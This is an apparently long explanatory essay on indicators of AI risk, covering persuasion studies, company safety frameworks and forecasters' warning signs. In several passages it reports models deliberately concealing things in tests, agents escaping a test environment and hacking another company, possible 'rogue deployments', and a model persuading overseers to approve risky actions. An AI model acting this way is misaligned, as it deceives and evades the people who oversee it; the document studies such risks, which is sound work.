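Hacking suits AI unusually well because much of it is verifiable. An exploit either retrieves a secret file or it doesn't, and ExploitBench scores all 16 stages without a human or an AI judge. A model can therefore discard its own failed attempts. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

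Anthropic's work on ciphers shows how much it matters whether a result is easy to check. Its researchers could confirm the HAWK attack by running it. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. That attack requires far too much computation to run, so two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, although the model had found it in a week. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the two results as very different in quality.

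Persuasion has no equivalent check, because a program can't confirm that a message changed someone's mind. A persuader also can't make a thousand attempts on the same person and keep only the best one. General progress may still improve persuasion, but the rise in hacking ability is weak evidence that persuasion will improve as quickly.

Open-ended planning already lagged in Mythos Preview. In an outside test based on unpublished AI research, the model rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it judged the quality of its ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic decided that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It acknowledged that this was hard to demonstrate because the model did so well on any task clear enough to use as a formal test. General progress had greatly improved the model's ability to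 write exploits but had improved its research judgement much less.

Even within hacking, some skills are hard to check, such as staying hidden inside a company's network for months. AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulations, which would show whether models have improved at staying hidden as quickly as they have at breaking in.

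## Does a more capable model persuade people better?

Larger models persuade people somewhat better than smaller ones, but a model's post-training and instructions have often mattered more than its size. By 2026 the best models persuaded people better than champion debaters did in text conversations, apparently because they could supply more facts in less time. A new record in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that persuasion has improved.

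### How researchers measure persuasion

Persuasion studies need human participants, usually thousands of them. In a typical trial, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a treatment group, which chats with an AI that argues for the statement, or a control group, which chats with an AI about something unrelated. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again.

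Suppose both groups start with an average of 40. Afterwards the treatment group averages 52 and the control group averages 43. The treatment group rose 12 points, but the control group rose three without any persuasion, so the effect is 52 − 43 = 9 percentage points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation. Cicero's Diplomacy games had no such comparison. If the averages a month later are 47 and 43, four of the nine points have lasted, or 44%.

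An average effect of nine points could mean that everyone's opinion shifted slightly or that a few people changed their minds completely. Some trials instead count how many people support a policy or sign a petition. Nine points then means nine more people in every hundred, so the two kinds of results are not directly comparable.

### Single messages

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US political issues. Nearly 26,000 American adults either read a message or gave their opinion without reading one. Messages from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved readers' opinions by 5.8 points.

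Persuasion rose with the logarithm of model size. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 2.9 points, so going from 70 billion to 700 billion gains no more than going from 7 billion to 70 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, among the best models, were not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

Hackenburg and colleagues also scored whether the messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they controlled for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Small models seem to have done worse mainly because some of their messages failed to meet these basic requirements, and the best models already had perfect scores. But they had not planned this analysis in advance, and the apparent ceiling on persuasion applies to single messages from models they had not trained to persuade.

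### What makes a model persuasive in conversation?

In a later and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the effect of talking remained after a month.

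The researchers wanted to separate the effect of scale from that of *post-training*, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. They gave open models of different sizes the same post-training and found that larger ones were more persuasive. They also tested training aimed directly at persuasion, for which they built a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most.

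| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in the initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
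| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

Based on the trend for scale, a company would need about 160 times more computing power to match the gain between the two versions of GPT-4o. Outsiders can't clearly attribute this gain to general capability or to training for persuasion, because they don't know what OpenAI changed. The later version may have been better in general, or OpenAI may have trained it to write in a style that users liked and that also happened to persuade them.

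The reward model is a cleaner test of training for persuasion. It raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making the Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive AI may therefore not need access to a leading model.

The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. But the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods don't seem to have helped, because a Llama model told to invent information became less accurate but no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.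 About 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

The small gain from personalisation contrasts with an earlier result. For *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, their odds of agreeing with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. If someone had a 50% chance of moving towards a human opponent's view, that increase would raise it to about 64%. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

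The larger figure had a wide margin of error, from 26% to 161%, so the trial couldn't show precisely how much the personal information added. The *Science* study had more than 90 times as many participants and tested three ways of personalising arguments, none of which added more than one point. The *Science* study is the better guide to political conversations with strangers.

### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

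*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

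| Persuader | Effect on attitudes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to similar limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it argued only about as well as the coached champions. Its advantage had come from how much it wrote. Chatbots have been able to write faster than people for years, so this advantage didn't depend on the reasoning ability that later produced famous proofs.

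Both effects had mostly faded by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

Someone who wants to use persuasion to cause harm usually needs people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

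The strategies that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Of the eight strategies tested, giving people facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

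Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was only 0.05. With so few combinations, only a correlation above about 0.5 would have been distinguishable from chance. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a moderate link, but it makes opinion surveys a doubtful substitute for measuring behaviour.

The study with debaters also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Giving away part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition is also far easier than handing over a password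 or joining a criminal plot.

### How much follows from general capability?

The strongest claim that general capability matters comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 people and concluded that recent capability gains had made models much more persuasive. On immigration, the models raised support for a policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study using Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

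Newer models seem more persuasive, but the experiment can't show that general capability is the reason, because the models also differed in their post-training. The ranking of the models is evidence against a simple link between capability and persuasiveness. Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, yet it had the smallest persuasive effect of the four models in the second experiment, at 11.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest, at 18.7.

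Instructions made a large difference for only one of the four models, GPT-5. Its effect was 20.4 points when it was told simply to persuade, but 11.0 when it was told to rely on information. For the other three, the instructions changed the effect by only two or three points, less than the gap between Claude and Grok. Asking for information gave no overall advantage. This conflicts with the *Science* study, where it was the best strategy overall, so relying on information may not work for every model.

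The trials with human experts provide another check. The AI's effect was about 13 points in the experiment with debaters, held mostly in late 2025, and about the same in the experiment with canvassers the following spring, which included newer models. Scores in mathematics and hacking rose sharply over that winter, but persuasion showed no comparable jump. This check is rough because the two experiments used different sets of models and were only a few months apart.

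The evidence fits a threshold better than a steady rise in persuasiveness with general capability. A model needs to be capable enough to write clearly, follow instructions and recall relevant information, and leading models had reached that level by 2024. Since then, post-training, instructions and the amount of text have mattered more than further gains in general capability, at least in short political conversations. This is a reason not to assume that the general capability factor covers persuasion. A new mathematical proof or benchmark record should hardly change a forecast of persuasion, but a major change in how a company trains its chatbot to talk with users is a good reason to test persuasion again.

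### Outside a short survey

General capability may matter more in settings that these trials didn't cover. Participants talked with strangers, usually for less than 15 minutes. A personal assistant could talk with someone every day for years, remember their worries and choose when to raise a subject. That would require memory and long-term planning, which could both improve with general progress. Frequent conversations might also renew a persuasive effect before it faded. No trial has shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. People may trust a familiar assistant more, or they may learn to discount its advice.

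A small persuasive effect could matter if it reached enough people. If an AI reached ten million voters and changed one vote in a hundred, it would move 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Reaching those voters is the harder part. The participants were paid to read and reply, while most people ignore political messages. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that digital messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. An opposing campaign can also use the same models.

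A person planning a catastrophe may need to persuade only one employee with access to a laboratory or a data centre, so average effects are a poor guide to the risk. An AI could approach a thousand employees, although each refusal increases the chance that someone reports it. The weak results for personalisation are only slightly reassuring, because the models in those studies were given ordinary facts such as age and political views, while a criminal might know about a target's debts or a secret affair.

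People who oversee AI systems may read long, detailed messages from a model every day, which resembles the setting in which AI did best in the trials. Participants in those trials were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. An overseer with expert knowledge and access to records should do better, but a model would only have to convince a few such people to get a risky action approved.

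Seizing control of a government also takes more than favourable opinions. Officials and soldiers have to obey, often at personal risk, and rivals will try to stop the attempt. A 13-point shift on a survey about housing or taxes is very weak evidence that an AI could seize power.

### Why companies' policies differ

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The new *Preparedness Framework*, which replaced it in April 2025, tracked three categories and left persuasion out. OpenAI pointed instead to its rules against using its products for political manipulation. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that persuasion was no longer even a category for research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as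 a broader matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI has since addressed the subject again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks but does not define severity levels for it, as it does for hacking and weapons. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with influence operations better than testing models beforehand.

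By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to have some defences.

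Google DeepMind has also developed a test for this risk. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both how often models use manipulative tactics and how much they change people's attitudes and behaviour. Participants are randomly assigned to an AI or to a comparison without AI (Google DeepMind, 2026). The test is closer to the relevant danger than a survey of opinions alone, though it takes much longer than an automatic benchmark.

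Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Persuasion had no threshold of its own at that time, if thezvi is right that similar frameworks at other companies also lacked one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a large role to risk reports and outside review, which could cover persuasion without a fixed threshold. The company also looks for misuse of its released models. Hackenburg and colleagues cite its September 2026 misuse report among their evidence that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

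Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's legal framework gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as examples of severe harm. An attack on a power grid fits that description easily, but a slow campaign to mislead voters doesn't. It is also hard to choose a threshold, because no one knows how many points in a survey correspond to a dangerous amount of influence.

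OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for mass campaigns, where reach matters a lot and can only be seen after release. But monitoring can't protect people from a model that someone has downloaded and trained privately, as the result with the small Llama model shows. It also wouldn't have warned anyone in advance of the 3.5-point rise between two versions of GPT-4o. A trial before release could have detected that rise, while a general benchmark might well have missed it.

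## What do forecasters say would change their minds about AI risk?

One way to find useful warning signs is to ask people which events would change their estimate of AI risk, and by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two such studies with AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The superforecasters gave far more weight to real harm caused by AI than to new AI achievements, while the experts gave achievements more weight than the superforecasters did.

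### What the answer to a question is worth

The institute defines a question's value of information as how much its answer would change, on average, a person's forecast of some larger event. A question about an event that would alarm everyone can still have a low value if the event almost certainly won't happen.

The formula comes from McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*. Let *U* be the larger event, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100, and let *c* be a possible sign of it. In slightly simplified notation:

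value of information = P(*c*) × D(P(*U* if *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U* if not *c*), P(*U*))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *q* is from an old one *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The value is zero if the forecast stays the same. The largest possible value comes from learning for certain whether *U* will happen, and equals −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). Dividing by this maximum lets us compare people who start with very different forecasts.

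Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give numbers for a typical case. Someone thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a 20% chance of some reassuring event. Their forecast of catastrophe will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The formula gives D = 0.123 for the fall and 0.006 for the rise, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.006, or about 0.029. That is about 5% of 0.562, the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is the maximum for a 25% forecast.

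A dramatic event can also leave a forecast unchanged. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the published data from the second study, one participant gave a 3% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, including a breach that killed or injured at least 100 people. The participant's extinction forecast would have been 3% whether or not the attacks happened.

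### Signs that experts named

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of extinction risk. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom thought extinction unlikely, spent about a minute on each question. They later made more careful forecasts for 13 of these questions and for ten popular ones from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold.

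Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The table shows some results for all dates, as a percentage of the maximum value. Four to six experts rated each question in the second column.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6.34% | Not asked |
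| AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (by 2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers disable an expensive AI after it seeks power (by 2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think an extinction-level pathogen is feasible and cheap (by 2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively (by 2030) | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned (by 2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
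| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (by 2040) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI buys goods or services by itself on a large scale (by 2030) | 0.02% | 0.98% |

To the superforecasters, the question about a million deaths was 45 times as informative as the one about parity with humans. A popular question about language models playing chess scored 0.00%. But the experts found the parity question more informative than the one about AI shutting people out of everyday life. People who think a very capable AI would be dangerous by default have reason to worry when one arrives, while those who doubt this will want evidence of the danger before they worry.

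The exact ranking is unreliable because a few people had a large influence on it. One superforecaster saw a 0.5% chance of AI shutting people out of everyday life by 2030, but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. By the institute's formula, the question scored 25% of the maximum for that person and averaged about 0.5% for the other seven. Without that one answer, the interview questions' advantage would shrink from ninefold to about sixfold. The comparison also favoured those questions because the team picked most of the finalists for high first-round scores but chose the popular questions by number of users.

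People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of seven superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, even though none of the four events in the later survey had happened. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that other news, or thinking through the scenarios, may have changed the forecasters' minds.

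### Eight weeks of argument

The second study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle their disagreement. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The larger event was an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

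The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change had nothing to do with the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates most. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effect on the economy were weak cruxes. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory. The concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years of progress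 passed without such a finding.

But even this crux would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is partly for a mathematical reason. Someone whose forecasts are consistent can't expect to become more worried on average, because the possible rises and falls must cancel out. The gap should therefore narrow on average only if the two sides disagree about how likely the event is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the researchers add that if one question could settle much of a large disagreement, people would probably already disagree less.

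The two groups also expected many of the same achievements. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. An achievement that both groups expect can do little to settle their disagreement. The groups differed much more about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

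A disaster could even lower forecasters' risk estimates, because people might respond to it. The concerned participants said they would worry less after a series of AI incidents that killed many people or did great damage. Yet in *Conditional Trees*, experts said their extinction estimates would nearly double, on average, if AI shut people out of everyday life. Replying to a reader, Forecasting Research Institute researchers suggested that this kind of harm might provoke a weaker response or be harder to recover from. They also warned that very few experts had answered. The question about a million deaths avoids this ambiguity by specifying that the response is ineffective.

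### Which signs have appeared?

Most of the questions due by 2030 are still open, but at least one seems to have been answered already. The answer to the question about deception is yes if a leading company publicly reports that its own advanced model behaved deceptively. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes deliberately concealed things in tests. In 2023, the superforecasters put the chance of a yes by 2030 at 32%, and said on average that a yes would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 3.2. A new survey could show whether their estimates have risen that much.

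The question about power-seeking came close to resolving "yes" in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Hacking without human direction is on the question's list of power-seeking behaviours, and those models surely cost more than the required $5 million to develop. But the developer must also try to disable or destroy the AI because of what it did, and stopping a test may not count. The superforecasters had given a 38% chance of a "yes" by 2050, and the behaviour itself appeared very early in that period.

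One popular question asked whether an AI would "escape containment" by 2029. To count, the AI must end up running on a second server without anyone having copied it there on purpose. Breaking into a server, as happened in the July incident, does not meet that condition by itself.

The crux about replication has become much more plausible since 2023. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also finds that some of the skills a model would need to evade human control are improving.

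METR's finding does not show that an AI could copy itself and stay running while people tried to stop it. Agents inside a company already have its computers and may have access to its models, whereas an escaped AI would have to find its own. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study doubted that the parts of the crux were equally hard. Leading models need specialised hardware, and the reader thought that setting one up elsewhere would take a team of engineers. Testing each step separately, as *RepliBench* does, could help to settle whether some are harder than others.

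The events in the questions that the superforecasters found most informative have not happened. No AI has unintentionally killed a million people, and no country has reported AI shutting out its citizens on the scale the question requires. Of the questions from the interviews, the superforecasters found the one about AI buying things by itself least informative, and it may be close to resolving yes. It could do so if products that make complex purchases without human help reach a million users, which is one of the ways to meet its conditions.

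### How the 2022 tournament fared

From June to October 2022, the institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

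By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
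| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The median superforecaster expected an olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the median expert expected one in 2030. The experts' probability for the result was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives a combined ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour, but this greatly overstates the evidence because the same advances in language models raised all the scores.

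The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. If experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, their forecasts will be more accurate when progress happens to be fast than when it is slow.

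Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a simple program that assumed current trends would continue. A person's accuracy also did not correlate significantly with their views on long-run risk, so the results do not show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

This is a weak test, though. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or had nothing to do with AI. Even perfect forecasts of test scores would be little evidence that a person understands how a very capable AI would behave. The sceptics' poor record on AI progress is a good reason to distrust their predicted dates, but a weaker one to distrust their view that capable AI will remain controllable.

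One of the tournament's questions due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks several hundred experts for new forecasts. In 2025 they gave the fastest of three scenarios for 2030 an average probability of about 23%. In that scenario AI could, among other things, compress years of research into days or weeks. AI had already done this in parts of mathematics by autumn 2026. The panel's main advantage is that it questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether a surprise changes their later forecasts.

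### A bet on the olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected fairly gradual progress, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt changes. In an exchange in November 2021, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The second figure is twice the first, so a gold medal by then would count modestly in Yudkowsky's favour.

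In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post from February 2022, Christiano wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs, which forecasters rarely do. He thought it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3.

AI reaching the gold-medal standard in July 2025 was minor news to people who had followed the field closely. Someone who adjusts their beliefs a little every month may never notice how far they have moved, or may claim to have expected the result all along. Christiano's post makes it possible to measure the whole change since 2022. It also limits that change, because he judged in advance that even a result he thought very unlikely should only double his odds.

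### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that people should not wait for a universally accepted warning about AI. He described a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In his view, a fire alarm does less to inform people than to let them leave without looking foolish. He predicted that no event before general AI would let people act on AI risk in the same way.

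In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether other people in their own group would change their minds, which fits this account. Rosenberg and colleagues favour a more charitable explanation, that people whose reasoning you trust have probably learned something important if they change their minds. Either way, a group may react late if its members are all waiting for one another to change their minds.

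But people respond to partial signs more than the strong version of Yudkowsky's claim implies. Governments and the public responded to GPT-4's release quickly enough that three concerned participants lowered their risk estimates. Different people react to different events, so concern can spread without one event that alarms everyone.

### Do people keep moving their warning signs?

In September 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accused many of his colleagues of rejecting the signs they had once asked for. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years earlier, sceptics like him thought AI would not take over the world without plenty of warning. They would first see agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and AI solving Millennium Prize Problems. Both had now happened. He calls it a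 "neverending shell game" when people respond to each achievement by naming another that AI has not reached yet.

One reply is that some of the old signs were badly chosen. In 1979, Hofstadter expected that winning at chess would require general intelligence. Deep Blue won without it, so it made sense to drop chess as a sign. A sceptic in 2006 might similarly have assumed that solving a Millennium problem would take years of independent planning. OpenAI's agents did it in 88 hours, with people choosing the target and pooling the best ideas. Since the proof didn't require long-term independent planning, the sceptic can reasonably ask for better evidence of that ability.

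This reply works for the proof but not for the hacking. Agents that escape a test environment and attack another company are already showing part of the feared behaviour, so nobody has to infer it from some other skill. Even a sceptic who no longer treats the proof as a warning sign had expected it to come later, which is a reason to expect other capabilities sooner.

Aaronson is sure that if the news of 2026 were sent back twenty years, his younger self would see in it the beginning of a singularity. This thought experiment is a good way to check whether people have forgotten their old standards, but it is weak evidence that those standards were right. In 1979, Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, so news of Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov would have led him to the wrong conclusion. Aaronson is therefore more convincing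 when he argues that sceptics should change their views substantially than when he treats what they would once have believed as settling the matter.

### Writing the signs down first

The best way to keep people from redefining the warning signs later is to record them before anything happens. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the researchers on both studies, points out that policy debates usually assume the risks are large enough to matter, yet participants seldom state their starting probability. Without that number, nobody can tell afterwards whether they changed their minds.

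A useful record should include the current forecast, the probability that the sign will appear, and the forecasts that would follow if it did or didn't. Writing these down exposes mistakes. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 40% chance that evaluators will find a certain capability, and says the finding would raise their forecast to 30%. The chance of both the finding and the catastrophe would then be 0.4 × 30% = 12%, which can't be right if the total chance of catastrophe is 10%. McCaslin and colleagues' forecasters often made this mistake at first and had to revise their answers.

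The record should also include what the sign is meant to show, because a precisely worded question can fail to measure it. One expert interviewed for *Conditional Trees* named AI systems helping to develop other AI systems as such a sign. The resulting question, due in 2026, is instead about AI-written review articles, AI-written commercial apps, and whether mechanical engineers could do their research without AI. AI companies now use agents extensively in their own research, which is what the expert had in mind, but the answer to the question could still be no.

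Some thresholds also become too easy. One of several conditions in the question about a capable and aligned AI by 2070 is an average score of at least 90% on a test of 57 subjects. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, so this must have seemed demanding, but leading models passed it in 2024. Anyone can revise such a threshold honestly by publishing the new one, with a reason, before the next result arrives. Metaculus and Manifold host several of the institute's questions, where people can record dated forecasts and revisions.

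## How do the proposed leading indicators compare?

A leading indicator has to change long enough before a dangerous capability appears for someone to act. None of the measures proposed so far does this well for every danger. The measures most closely related to the danger usually change late, and the earlier ones are only loosely related to any particular skill.

### What a good indicator needs

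*Closeness* to the dangerous capability matters most. Renting a server without help is closer to autonomy than passing a mathematics exam. *Warning time* also matters, and the amount needed depends on the response. A company can restrict access to a model in a day, but a hospital may need months to repair its software.

An indicator should also have *resistance to targeted training*, so that a company can't easily raise the score without improving the underlying skill. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress and found that three sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on the coding test WeirdML, did not. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not focused on in their reinforcement learning. Part of the acceleration may therefore be progress on the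 kinds of tasks that companies train for. *General capability and capabilities generally* warns that the Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons could both have accelerated in 2024 because of a shared measurement flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The test also needs *room before the ceiling*. A low score can show that a model lacks a skill, but a nearly perfect score can't show how far the model's ability exceeds what the test measures. By early 2026, the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's time horizon tasks, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). Finally, *visibility* means outsiders can see the result without waiting for a company to announce it.

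The table gives rough ratings for seven kinds of indicator. A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number, pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, and an uplift trial compares what people can do with and without AI.

| Indicator | Closeness | Warning time | Resistance to targeted training | Room before the ceiling | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | Low to moderate | Months, from the trend | Moderate | Good while new tests are added | Good for released models |
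| Pretraining loss | Low | Potentially the longest | Weak if companies want to look less capable | Probably good | Poor |
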